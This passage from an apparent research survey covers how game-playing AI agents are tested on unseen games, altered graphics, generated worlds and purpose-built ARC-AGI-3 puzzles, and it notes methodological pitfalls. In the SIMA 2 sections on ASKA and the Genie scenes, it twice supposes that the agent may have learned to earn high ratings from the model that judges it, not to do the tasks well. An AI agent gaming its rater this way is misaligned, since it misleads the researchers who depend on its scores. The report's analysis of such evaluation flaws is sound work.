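Two other large projects use "unseen" more loosely. ByteDance's Seed group trained the agent in *Game-TARS* (2025) on more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games, plus ordinary text and images. Its best-known result is on Minecraft, where one version of the agent completed 72.0% of tasks that involve moving around the world, 55.4% of menu tasks such as crafting, and 66.1% of combat tasks.

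Game-TARS trained on a large amount of Minecraft, although the caption of its paper's opening figure lists this kind of open-world play among "unseen 3D virtual environments". The researchers controlled the random seeds so that the starting setups were new, so the evaluation tests new tasks and layouts in a familiar game. The MineDojo tasks are set in a game that was held out from training for SIMA 2 but not for Game-TARS, so a table comparing the two agents' Minecraft scores would be misleading.

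Luo and colleagues draw the same distinction for Gamer, an agent that trained heavily on the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. On two held-out side quests, it reached 34.4% and 47.9% of milestones after a first stage of training on recorded gameplay. Instruction tuning on about 1,000 hours of annotated play, followed by reinforcement learning, raised those figures to 80.0% and 83.6%, a large improvement on new tasks in a game the agent had already trained on.

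Game-TARS was tested on environments absent from its training: four browser games from the website Poki, four maps in ViZDoom (a research platform based on the 1993 shooter Doom), and the simple 3D simulator MiniWorld. On Poki, the agent beat first-time human players at a jumping game and a flying game. On nearly all the ViZDoom maps, it earned more reward than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

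Each model's Poki score is its best from at least five runs per game, and the human score is the best among at least four people. Like the best of several checkpoint scores, these overstate typical performance, and they favor agents whose results vary widely. Racing, jumping and endless running are also common genres, so an agent trained on 500 games has probably played something similar. The Poki games were not in the training set, but they are a doubtful test of how well the agent handles games unlike those it trained on.

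To measure the value of playing many games, the group also added 200 billion tokens of training data from other games, and success on Minecraft rose from 42% to 65%. Skill evidently carries over between games, though the agent had also practised Minecraft.

NitroGen's headline result is further from zero-shot because the model was fine-tuned on the test game. In their abstract, Magne and colleagues report that it transfers to unseen games with up to 52% relative improvement in task success over models trained from scratch. They left one game out of the training collection, trained on the rest, and then fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of recorded play from the missing game. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings with the same computing budget.

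They did this for a *roguelike*, in which each run has newly generated levels, and for a 3D action role-playing game. The table shows the gains.

| Held-out game | Tasks | Gain over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| 3D action game, 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| 3D action game, 30 hours of data | Navigation | 25% |
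| 3D action game, 30 hours of data | Specific to the game | 5% |

The gains are relative, so a rise in success from 25% to 38% would count as a 52% gain. Magne and colleagues suggest that the roguelike benefited less because games of its kind were rarer in training. The last three rows show that the model had learned from other games how to fight and get around, but hardly anything that helped with mechanics specific to the new game. Like the fine-tuning of Multi-Game Decision Transformers on new Atari games, the experiment is not a zero-shot test.

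The model also played 10 commercial games without fine-tuning, with three tasks per game and five attempts at each, and completed a fair share of the tasks across various genres. But these games were not held out from training, and Magne and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen parts of the ones with fixed layouts. They found no significant difference between its results on those games and on games that generate new levels. This is evidence against simple memorisation of layouts, but it cannot show how the model would perform in a game it was not trained on.

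### Newer tests across games

Results from 2026 are closer to the zero-shot standard, though they are small or informal. *Player-1* (October 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that played Watch Dogs 2, an open-world action game absent from both its supervised training and its reinforcement learning. Working only from the screen, the agent walked through city streets, approached an objective, got into a vehicle and drove. Like the trial of SIMA 2 in The Gunk, this demonstrates some skills but gives no success rate. Watch Dogs 2 came out in 2016 and has had years of coverage, so the underlying model's pretraining data may include a good deal about it.

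Player-1 also improved on 300 Minecraft tasks. Supervised training on recordings of play raised the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate only from 9.21% to 10.54%. Luo and colleagues report that the same model reached 38.33% after reinforcement learning in sixteen synthetic environments, compared with 12.63% for the strongest rival they list. Most of the improvement therefore came from training in the synthetic environments, which is encouraging for transfer. The result counts as a test on an unseen game only if the recordings contained no Minecraft.

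Yi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, which Luo and colleagues also describe. They wrote rule-based programs to play two or three browser games, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the programs, and tested it on two other browser games, GeoDash and Doodle Jump. The model succeeded at the first task in 26 of 30 attempts on GeoDash and 24 of 30 on Doodle Jump, compared with 19 and 12 for the best baseline.

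On the second task, every method scored 0 out of 30 because the goal was too far away to reach in the 100 steps allowed per attempt. Measured by progress towards the goal, the model got 58.0% of the way in GeoDash, about level with the best baseline's 59.6%, and 39.4% of the way in Doodle Jump, against 24.3%. So transfer clearly helped on the easier task in both games and on the harder task in Doodle Jump, where the success rate alone would have hidden the difference. Testers who pick a title should check that its tasks can be completed within the limits of the test and, where possible, record partial progress.

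A larger project, Game2Player, turned web games into 568 environments with 3,436 tasks. Training on the resulting 307 hours of play raised a 9-billion-parameter model's progress on a separate benchmark, GameWorld, from 30.0% to 53.1%. How much of this substantial gain reflects transfer to new kinds of play depends on how closely GameWorld's games resemble the training games.

### A game newer than the model

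A strict release-date test became possible in March 2026 with Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player fights a series of enemies and adds cards to a deck along the way. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as February 16, 2026. The game went on sale 17 days later, according to Mega Crit's *Slay the Spire 2 Releases in Early Access on March 5, 2026* (2026). In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) included a recording from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, of GPT-5.6 Sol winning one of the game's randomised daily challenges. The model played through Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

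The dates make it very unlikely that the model had learned the game from players' guides or recordings, but the game was not wholly unfamiliar. It is a sequel to Slay the Spire, which GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten in a run that the research group Epoch AI streamed. Mega Crit's announcement shows four playable characters, and two of them, the Ironclad and the Silent, come from the first game. Much of what the model knew about the original would have been useful in the sequel. Unlike The Gunk, the sequel has an excellent release date for this kind of test but differs little from a game the model already knew.

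It is also a single win, and OpenAI does not say how many attempts came before it or whether the agent could search the web, where guides had been building up since March. Even if Mollick tried only once, the win does not rule out a success rate as low as about 5%, because an agent with that rate would still win one attempt in twenty.

Experiments with more runs provide only slightly stronger evidence. Luo and colleagues compared different kinds of memory in AgenticSTS, an agent for Slay the Spire 2, with ten runs per condition. They regard samples of that size as exploratory.

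Testing an agent on a new game can be quick. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026), a blogger describes spending $100 and an evening having Anthropic's Claude play the game live, the same month the game came out.

### How a title is used up

Once an agent trains on a game, that game is no longer held out for that agent. For example, after testing SIMA 2 in ASKA, the SIMA Team had it practise there. For each attempt, one Gemini model could propose a task, and another rated a video of the result from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on the rated attempts.

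The team first tried this with a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. At the start, the agent passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it passed them all, and its average rating was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

These ratings came from the same model that supplied the training reward, so the agent may have learned in part to produce videos that the model rates highly. A second trial is more convincing. Gemini also chose the practice tasks, focusing on weak skills such as using ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from the menus in the training games and had given SIMA 2 trouble. A person then gave the trained agent instructions during the game's early stages. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2.

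Later versions of the agent may also carry this exposure, because the team said in announcing *SIMA 2* that the agent's own experience could help train its next version. Testers of a later SIMA would need to know whether any of its training data came from ASKA, even if nobody had trained that version in the game directly. They could still use ASKA to test a copy of SIMA 2 saved before the practice, which is a good reason to keep one.

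A game can also stop being a valid held-out test without the agent training on it. If developers examine the agent's failures in ASKA and change its prompt or training recipe in response, they are fitting the agent to ASKA, just as tuning on test seeds fits an agent to those seeds. A recently released game stops being new once models are trained on later data. Slay the Spire 2 was new to GPT-5.6 Sol, but training data that runs into the summer of 2026 may include guides to the game.

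## Changing how the game world looks

Testers can tell whether an agent misreads the screen or misunderstands the rules by changing a game's graphics and keeping its rules the same. In a new game, the graphics and rules usually both change, so a failure could have either cause.

### Dividing the loss between seeing and playing

The full design has four tests. For example, if an agent had trained on one survival game, testers would run it on the original game, a copy with redrawn graphics, a copy with altered rules (such as wood now requiring an axe) and a copy with both changes. They would keep the tasks, starting points and time limits the same.

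| | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar appearance | 80% | 50% |
| New appearance | 60% | 20% |

An ordinary test on a held-out title gives only the 80 and the 20, so it can't show how much of the 60-point loss comes from new graphics and how much from new rules. The other two cells show that new graphics alone lower the score by 20 points and new rules alone lower it by 30. The remaining 10 points are lost only when both change. This is plausible, because an agent works out new rules by watching what its actions do, which is harder if it misreads the screen.

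Testers who want to divide the whole loss between the two changes can average over both orders of making the changes. New graphics lower the score by 20 points if they come first and by 30 if they come second (from 50% to 20%), so their share is 25 points, and the share of the new rules is 35. The extra loss from combining the changes depends on whether their effects are assumed to add or multiply. If success required both seeing and playing correctly, and the two were independent, the agent would keep 75% of its successes under new graphics and 62.5% under new rules, and would score 80% × 0.75 × 0.625 = 37.5% with both changes. The extra loss would then be 17.5 points, compared with 10 if the effects add.

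There is a formal reason to attribute the loss in the left-hand column to how the agent responds to what it sees. Let φ₁(s) and φ₂(s) be two ways of drawing the same game state s. For an agent that acts on the current screen alone, π(a | φ₁(s)) and π(a | φ₂(s)) are two rules for choosing an action a in state s. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) proves that the agent's score under each appearance equals the score of the matching rule in one unchanged game. The whole gap in score therefore comes from the agent choosing different actions in the same states. The proof covers agents without memory, but the basic point also holds for agents that remember earlier frames, since only the pictures differ.

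The attribution is valid only if the new graphics still show everything a player needs. Heavy darkness can hide a wolf from human players too, so testers should check that people play the redrawn version about as well as the original. They should check the new rules in a similar way, because those may simply make the game harder.

### From new colours to photorealism

Changes to a game's appearance can be as small as a new tint or as large as a different kind of image, and the larger ones are harder to make without changing something else too.

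| Change | Example | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and textures | A shifted hue, a new tablecloth | Little, unless a colour has a meaning in the game |
| Lighting and camera | A dark room, a lower viewpoint | What the player can see, and where things sit on the screen |
| Art style | Blocky trees, redrawn icons | Menus, score displays, the shapes that identify objects |
| Photorealism | A street that looks filmed | Clutter, scale and often the physics |

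For the first two kinds, researchers can draw the same moment of play twice. *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (2026) does this for simulated robots, pairing 40 ordinary images with 1,200 altered ones that show the same simulator states under different lighting, backgrounds, sensor noise and camera positions. Each kind of change comes in several strengths, so researchers can see how large a change has to be before performance suffers.

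Cherepanov and colleagues trace the history of visual tests built before 2025, which varied in how tightly they controlled the changes. Obstacle Tower (2019) and LevDoom (2022) put agents in 3D games where many features varied at once. In 2021, Hansen and Wang randomised the colours of simulated control tasks and played moving video behind them, and the Distracting Control Suite introduced separate settings for different distractions. RL-ViGen (2023) extended visual testing to walking, object handling, navigation and driving, with changes in texture, lighting and viewpoint. DMC-VB and Distracting Meta-World (both 2024) added irrelevant visual clutter without changing the task.

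*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Procgen among the benchmarks for visual generalisation. Cherepanov and colleagues object to using Procgen this way because a new level changes the layout along with the appearance, so a drop in score can't be attributed to either. Their objection seems right, and it also applies to most of the older 3D tests.

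### One visual change at a time

*KAGE-Bench* avoids the problem with a simple platform game in which the agent runs and jumps to the right. Each of its 34 test pairs changes one visual setting between training and testing. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train ten agents from scratch for 25 million steps. They averaged the results within six groups of pairs.

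| What changed | Success, familiar look | Success, changed look | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 83% | 11% | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Colour of the level layout | 86% | 32% | 62.8% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 53.3% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% | 30.9% |
| The agent's own character | 76% | 60% | 21.1% |

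Rotating the hue by 180 degrees reduced the agents' successes by 98.8%, while changing the character from a teal circle to a skeleton reduced them by 21.4%, though a person would find the hue change trivial and the new character conspicuous. The kinds of change are ordered by how far they move the picture from the original, and that order therefore doesn't predict how much an agent's performance will drop.

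A policy that always holds right and jump, whatever is on the screen, finishes 59% of the time. Agents facing new filters, lighting, layout colours or backgrounds averaged less than that, so the new visuals must have misled them. They often kept moving even when they failed. With filters, the distance they covered fell by only 11.7% while their success rate collapsed, so a tester who recorded only distance would have missed most of the drop in performance.

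Agents handled new backgrounds much better after training on several different ones. Agents trained on a black background succeeded 98.9% less often when it became purple, lime or indigo, while those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds succeeded 18.8% less often on the same three new colours. Agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds succeeded just as often with a fourth. Adding training levels has a similar effect, but here a handful of backgrounds was enough.

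Cherepanov and colleagues picked the 34 pairs after a pilot study, to include both severe and mild cases, so a different selection would give different averages. They also recorded the best score each run reached at any point in training, separately for the familiar and the changed look, so a single frozen agent would probably lose more than the table shows.

Robots that learn from human demonstrations are also vulnerable to visual changes. *Mask World Model* (2026) trains robot policies on 50 demonstrations of each of four physical tasks, then tests them with new tablecloths, lighting and object colours. The model it proposes succeeded in 42.1% of these trials, against 19.2% and 12.5% for two other policies. A new tablecloth was the hardest change, with success rates of 27.5% for the proposed model and 3.8% for the weakest policy. These are success rates after the change, so they also reflect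 how capable each policy was to begin with.

### Held-out levels and held-out ways of drawing them

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, November 2026) comes closest to the two-by-two design with a new art style, although it crosses appearance with new levels instead of new rules. It uses 20 unpublished families of puzzle games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. Each family has 6 to 12 levels and, in nearly every case, ten *templates*, which are different ways of drawing the same game. A template can rotate or mirror the board, redraw the objects and score display, and reassign the colours. Switching templates can change up to 99% of the cells on the screen.

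Lehmann held out templates 5 to 9 and every second level, counting back from the last. The test set covered each held-out level under all the templates, from its normal start and from up to five positions reached by a few random moves.

A language model read a game's source code, with the held-out levels and templates removed, and then directly wrote the 57,289 weights of a small game-playing neural network, with no training. It could revise the weights up to three times after seeing how the network did on the levels it knew. For comparison, Lehmann trained the same network in the normal way, to imitate a program that solves the levels exactly.

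| Player | Known levels, known look | Known levels, new look | New levels, known look | New levels, new look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights written by GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 78% | 57% | 56% |
| Weights written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 43% | 39% | 33% |
| Weights trained by imitation | 92% | 13% | 15% | 7% |
| Imitation with recoloured and, where the rules allowed, flipped examples | 21% | 21% | 9% | 9% |

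GPT-6 Astra's networks lost 1 point to the new look, 22 to new levels, and 23 to both, so the separate losses add up to the combined loss. The imitation-trained network lost 79 points to the new look and 77 to new levels, but only 85 to both, because a score can't fall below zero. Separate losses can't be meaningfully added when scores are that close to zero, and either change alone was enough to ruin the network's performance.

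The written weights coped with new drawings because they didn't depend on particular colours. In their first layer, 73% of the channels that read colour treated many colours alike, either by applying one filter to at least eight colours or by repeating one detector for at least four. The language models' Python programs, which scored 97–100% on new levels, used similar methods, such as treating the most common colour as the background and matching objects by shape.

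Lehmann points out that this is not a fair comparison between writing weights and training them. The language models had read the rules and the drawing code for the known templates, and were warned in the prompt to expect new ones. The trained networks had only 15 to 30 level starts per family, plus variations on them. More data would evidently have helped, since a network trained on all the levels and templates reached 90% on the levels that the others had never seen. But it fell to 26% when Lehmann shuffled the colours. The agent in the last row of the table has the opposite problem: new graphics don't hurt its performance because it never learned to play well.

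### SIMA in generated scenes

Testing agents on photorealistic visuals is harder because few games have a photorealistic version. Google DeepMind has instead used its Genie models, which create a world from a picture or a description without a game engine. They generate each frame from the previous frames and the latest key press.

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) proposed turning images into playable worlds to create evaluation tasks that agents hadn't met in training. In one example, an image generator drew a forest with two houses, one with a red door and one with a blue door. Genie 2 made the picture playable, and a SIMA agent followed instructions to open each door. In another scene, a knight faced three archways, and the agent received instructions such as "Go up the stairs". Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most examples lasted 10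 to 20 seconds.

Genie 3 runs in real time at 24 frames per second. Its announcement, *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), showed a newer SIMA agent pursuing goals in several generated worlds. Genie 3 doesn't receive the agent's goal, so it can't tailor the world to help the agent reach it.

SIMA 2 was then tested in photorealistic Genie 3 scenes, both natural and urban, after training only in research environments and games such as Valheim. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent could find its way to particular points of interest in a wide range of these scenes. This fits the idea that Gemini supplied the ability to recognise real objects while the games taught the controls. But the paper gives only examples, with no success rate for these scenes and no comparison with SIMA 1 or people. The tasks were also mostly navigation, which needs little beyond steering towards something recognisable.

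A second experiment did produce scores. The SIMA Team let the agent practise in generated urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and tested it in natural scenes, with tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. A Gemini model again rated each video out of 100. Ratings rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The agent had not practised in the natural scenes, so some of the improvement transferred. As in ASKA, though, it had trained on ratings of the same kind, so it may partly have learned what earns high ratings rather than how to do the tasks better.

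### Why generated worlds make difficult tests

Genie produces only pictures, with no internal game state for a program to check, so people or another model must judge the video. SIMA's testers read on-screen messages in commercial games, but that method is unreliable here because, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, legible text often appears only when the description of the world supplies it. They also list a limited range of actions among Genie 3's weaknesses, which may be one reason the tests so far mostly involve walking to places.

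Generated worlds also drift, because small errors build up as the model draws each frame from the ones before it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put Genie 3's consistency at several minutes and its visual memory at about one minute. But TechSpot, reporting on a Google talk at the Game Developers Conference, says that worlds hold together for around a minute and then quickly break down into hallucinated graphics. An agent told to return to a house may fail because the house is no longer there. Parker-Holder and colleagues also published outtakes, including one in which a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

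*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends a hide-and-reveal test for this fault. Testers let an object leave the view, bring the view back, and check that the same object is where it should be. Running this test before any agent enters the world would show how long an episode can safely last.

The third difficulty is that newly generated scenes can still be familiar. The SIMA Team argues that these scenes can't have appeared in the training data, which is true of the exact scenes. But Genie 2 learned from a large collection of videos, and Gemini learned from internet-scale data that probably included much of the same sort of material. A generator asked for a forest will also tend to produce a typical one. Success in such scenes is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle a world that looks unlike anything on the internet.

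Generated worlds are also hard to use in the two-by-two design, because one network produces both the appearance and the physics. A tester who asks for the same street in a cartoon style may get different movement as well as different colours.

### Checking the generator before scoring the agent

Most researchers who score agents in generated worlds work with robots, because they can run the same policy on a physical robot and compare the results. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) is the most relevant example. The team edited photographs of a robot's table to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to pick up, and used Google's Veo video model to generate what would happen as the robot acted. They then built the same scenes physically. They ran more than 1,600 real trials across the project.

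In the generated videos, as in real trials, stray toys affected the strongest policy least, a new background more, and a new target object most. Predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, which is encouraging but based on only a handful of conditions. The videos also showed that new objects were hard because the robot reached for familiar ones, such as a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, people scored them, and the predicted success rates were consistently too low.

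Other generators err in the opposite direction. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that the models it used for comparison often overestimated success. *ProWorld* (2026) reduced the problem by adding examples of failure to a generator's training data. Before the change, a line fitted to its results implied that a policy that always failed in reality would score about 18% in the generated world. With the extra data, the implied score fell to about 11%. A generator trained mostly on examples of people succeeding may show the agent succeeding even when its actions would fail in reality.

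The choice of generator can matter more than the choice of agent. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compares five generators on the same robot policies, and their average error in predicting success rates ranged from 15.1 to 42.1 percentage points. Even the best generator understated the differences between policies. It predicted a 13.9% success rate for a barely trained policy that never succeeded on the physical robot, and 69.4% for a fully trained one that succeeded 87.1% of the time. It still ranked the four policies correctly, so a generated world may be good enough for ranking agents even when it can't accurately measure how well each one performs.

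Agents on general tasks have fared much worse. *Dual Exam* (2026) paired GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose the actions, with the video generator Seedance 2.5, which drew the results. It ran 150 cases in ten settings, including Minecraft, with one attempt of at most 20 steps each, and none succeeded. In one case the agent had to pack several things into a blue backpack and carry it to the door, but the backpack turned into a smaller blue pouch partway through. In an automated review, the generated worlds passed only 26.6% of checks on whether things stayed the same and actions had their proper effects, and 12.7% in Minecraft. The agent responded to 9.2% of the visible inconsistencies.

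Both the agents and the generators performed badly, and the zero score doesn't show which of them caused a given failure, so the researchers then tested them separately. They gave agents a fixed environment and generators a fixed sequence of actions to carry out. *WorldFailBench* (2026) instead starts the same policy from the same position in a generated world and a trusted one, and compares how and at what stage it fails in each. Someone testing a game agent could similarly copy a scene from a real game and have the agent play it once in the game's own engine and once in the generator. The engine would supply the true state that the generator lacks, and any difference between the two scores would measure the generator's effect on the test.

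## Building new test games and keeping them private

Testers who can't find a game they are certain is new to an agent can make one. Such a game needs no licence, has no walkthroughs online, and is simple to score because its makers can read its internal state. But designing it costs money, and it stays new only while its makers keep it secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of general reasoning, built 135 such games for ARC-AGI-3 and has described the work in unusual detail.

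The games are turn-based puzzles on a grid of coloured cells. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the first three to appear. In ls20, the player crosses a map with a symbol that must change several times to match its target. In ft09, the player matches a pattern on the screen. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches a set height.

### From a half-page idea to a finished game

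*ARC-AGI-3* describes four stages that every game goes through, and the foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, added details in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

1. A developer writes the idea down in about half a page, and the whole team criticises it before anyone writes code.
2. The developer builds a prototype, and colleagues play it.
3. People from outside who have never seen the game play it. If too few of them finish, it goes back to the developer.
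4. The team assigns the finished game to the public, semi-private or private set.

The foundation began with one designer and one engineer, who worked in Unity, a standard commercial game engine. They found it too slow for such simple games and wrote their own engine in Python, which had to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. Speed matters for the automatic checks. At 1,000 frames per second, a million random moves take about 17 minutes.

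The foundation eventually hired eleven developers. It had expected each developer to finish one game before starting the next, but they produced more when they had three or four games under way at different stages. Thinking of a new game was often harder than programming it. Kamradt said that recruiting, managing and paying the developers took much more effort than expected, and that the foundation changed how it paid them halfway through and dismissed some of them.

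### What a game may contain

The designers let the games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions that children have by about age four. The player may need to know that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries, insides and holes, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers ban numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

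These bans remove the cues that language models use best. SIMA 2 relied on on-screen words in The Gunk, but ARC-AGI-3 games have no text. The games' names are also secret, because a name can give away the goal, so each game has a four-character code instead.

Players also get no instructions, rules or stated goal, as ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, so they have to discover what counts as winning. The first level is deliberately easy and teaches the basic interaction. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. Every game needs several mechanics and at least six levels, and the studio rejects games that only scale up one mechanic. In such a game, an agent that understood the first level would have little left to learn.

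The games should also not resemble existing ones, because resemblance can hurt an agent as well as help it. Kamradt said that early models often mistook a game for Battleships or Pac-Man and could not correct the mistake.

### The novelty test

To check that two of its own games differ enough, the foundation compares the programs that solve them. Write L(A) and L(B) for the lengths of two separate solvers and L(A, B) for the length of one program that solves both games. The games are probably too alike if

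L(A, B) ≤ ½ × (L(A) + L(B)).

Suppose the solvers for two games have 400 and 600 lines. The limit is half their combined length, or 500 lines. If someone can write a 450-line program that solves both games, the pair fails the test. If the shortest such program has 700 lines, the pair passes, even though combining the solvers saves 300 lines.

The test is more lenient than it looks. A program that solves both games also solves the second, so if the shortest solver for the second game has 600 lines, the joint program must have at least 600. The pair then passes whatever the games have in common, because the joint program only has to be longer than 500 lines. Suppose the joint program has 650 lines. The first game takes 400 lines alone but adds only 50 here, so the second game already contains seven-eighths of it, and the pair still passes.

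If both solvers are as short as possible, a pair can fail only when the solvers have the same length and one program solves both games. The test catches other pairs only because people write longer solvers than necessary, for instance by listing the moves for each level. A stricter version would compare the extra lines with the length of the shorter solver. Here the ratio is 50 out of 400, or 12.5%, which would correctly mark the first game as almost redundant.

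Solver length is also a poor measure of how hard a game is to figure out. Two games might need very different programs but require the same discovery, for example that a shrinking bar at the edge of the screen counts the remaining moves. An agent that has learned this in one game has a head start in the other. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of games, since 135 games make 9,045 pairs. The foundation presents the comparison as a practical check, which seems right.

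### Checks against luck

An agent that presses keys at random should not be able to win. In the 2025 preview, random search could beat some of the first designs without any reasoning. The foundation now accepts a level only if random play wins it no more than once in 10,000 tries. The tutorial level is an exception. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

In a level with five keys where any wrong press ends the try, random play finds a five-press solution once in 3,125 tries, which is too often to meet the limit. It finds a six-press solution once in 15,625 tries, so that level passes. Real levels allow some mistakes and have more than one solution, so the studio has to measure how often random play wins.

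It does so in two ways. First, a program makes random moves, up to 50,000 in one run and a million in the next, and it must not win any level after the tutorial during the longer run. Another million-move run checks for crashes and broken screens. These runs alone could not enforce the limit. If a try lasts 100 moves, a million moves make 10,000 tries, and a level that random play wins exactly once in 10,000 tries would go the whole run without a win about 37% of the time.

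The second method maps the level. Starting from the opening position, a program tries every valid action, records the state that each one leads to, and merges states that it reaches by different routes. On a complete map, the chance w(s) that random play wins from state s is the average of its chances from the states one action away:

w(s) = (1 / |A(s)|) × Σ w(s′),

where A(s) is the set of valid actions, the sum runs over the states s′ they lead to, and w is 1 at a win and 0 at a loss. The level needs a limit on lives or moves, because random play that can go on for ever will eventually win almost anything. When a level has too many states to map completely, the partial map still puts bounds on the answer.

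Purely random play is a weak test, though. The winner of the preview competition, StochasticGoose, was a small network that learned which actions changed the picture and concentrated on those. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. If a level requires two correct clicks in order on a grid of 4,096 cells, random clicking succeeds about once in 17 million tries, but an agent that has found the only ten cells that respond succeeds once in 100. The level passes the random-play check by a wide margin but is still easy to beat by trial and error. The foundation guards against this kind of agent with its scoring formula, RHAE, which gives very little credit to an agent that uses many more actions than people do.

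### Checks with first-time players

A game that no agent can solve is a useful test only if people can solve it. The foundation tests each game on ten members of the public and keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level the first time they play. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players finished the public game r11l, while six of twelve finished tr87.

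Players come to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and receive no instructions. They get one attempt at each game, though they may restart the level they are on. Staff ask them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stop them after 30. When a game fails, the team looks for the level where most players gave up and watches the replays to see what confused them.

The controlled setting corrects a flaw in the preview, in which people played online. The foundation counted only each player's first recorded run, but it couldn't be sure that run was the player's first, because anyone could play anonymously before logging in.

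The two-out-of-ten rule is fairly loose. If only one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers finish it is still 26%. If three people in ten can, the chance is 85%. A game that fails can also be revised and tested again. Some of the accepted games are therefore probably too hard for most people, and the foundation's statement that humans can solve all of them means that somebody solved each one.

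### Sorting the games into three sets

In all, the foundation tried out 414 candidate games on 486 people. It divided the 135 games in the benchmark as follows.

| Set | Games | Who has access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | To show what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Companies whose models the foundation tests through their own interfaces | To score leading models |
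| Private | 55 | The organisers and a few partners | To score competition entries |

The public games are deliberately easier, and the foundation never includes scores on them in its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves, much as the Brute replayed button presses on Atari. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from the hidden games.

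The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the foundation designed them to differ in kind. They use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public set. The foundation did this because the two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles whose public and hidden tasks were much alike. A developer could have a model write huge numbers of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. This training covers the hidden tasks so densely that they are no longer really new, even though nobody has leaked them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that something like this had happened to both benchmarks, by accident or by design, but they could not tell how much it had raised scores.

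For the same reason, the foundation switched from mostly public to mostly hidden material. It says ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for each private one. (*ARC Prize 2025* lists 400 public training tasks and 240 hidden ones, so the foundation must have counted public tasks differently to get the larger ratio.) ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, more than four hidden games for each public one. The public set, once training material, is now only a demonstration, and it gives developers little to copy if they want to imitate the hidden games.

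The public and private games are less separate than "differ in kind" suggests. They all come from one studio, use the same grid and the same few controls, and open with an easy level. An agent can learn these conventions from the public games and use them in the private ones.

A drop in score between the sets is also hard to interpret. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones in July 2026. The difference in difficulty alone could explain that gap.

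The reversal also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Researchers can study the 25 public games and 342 recordings of people playing them, but they have to rely on the foundation's claims about the quality and novelty of the other 110 games.

### Two cheaper sources of new games

Most research groups cannot afford eleven developers. Two projects from 2026 had language models do the programming and took the game ideas from other sources.

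Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) rebuild popular games in *AI GameStore*. They collected the top games from Apple's App Store in 15 countries, along with 500 independent games from the PC store Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5. A language model then narrowed these to 100 games that were playable within a few minutes, simple enough to program for a web browser and possible to score, and that didn't need special knowledge the way poker does.

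Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description of the original. A program tested the result for bugs, and then one of the researchers played it and told the model what to fix. This took an average of 4.7 rounds of about two minutes each, and the whole process took about half an hour per game. The team published 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

Ying and colleagues rebuilt the games partly to avoid copyright problems and partly because AI companies' undisclosed training data may cover the originals. Rebuilding solves the copyright problem better than the training-data problem, because the copies are faithful enough that what a model learned from text about the original still applies. When the researchers asked people to compare clips of the new games with clips of their originals, average similarity ratings were 79.7 out of 100 for appearance and 85.6 for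 mechanics, compared with 11.5 and 16.8 for clips of unrelated games. The popularity filter makes the training-data problem worse because it selects well-documented games.

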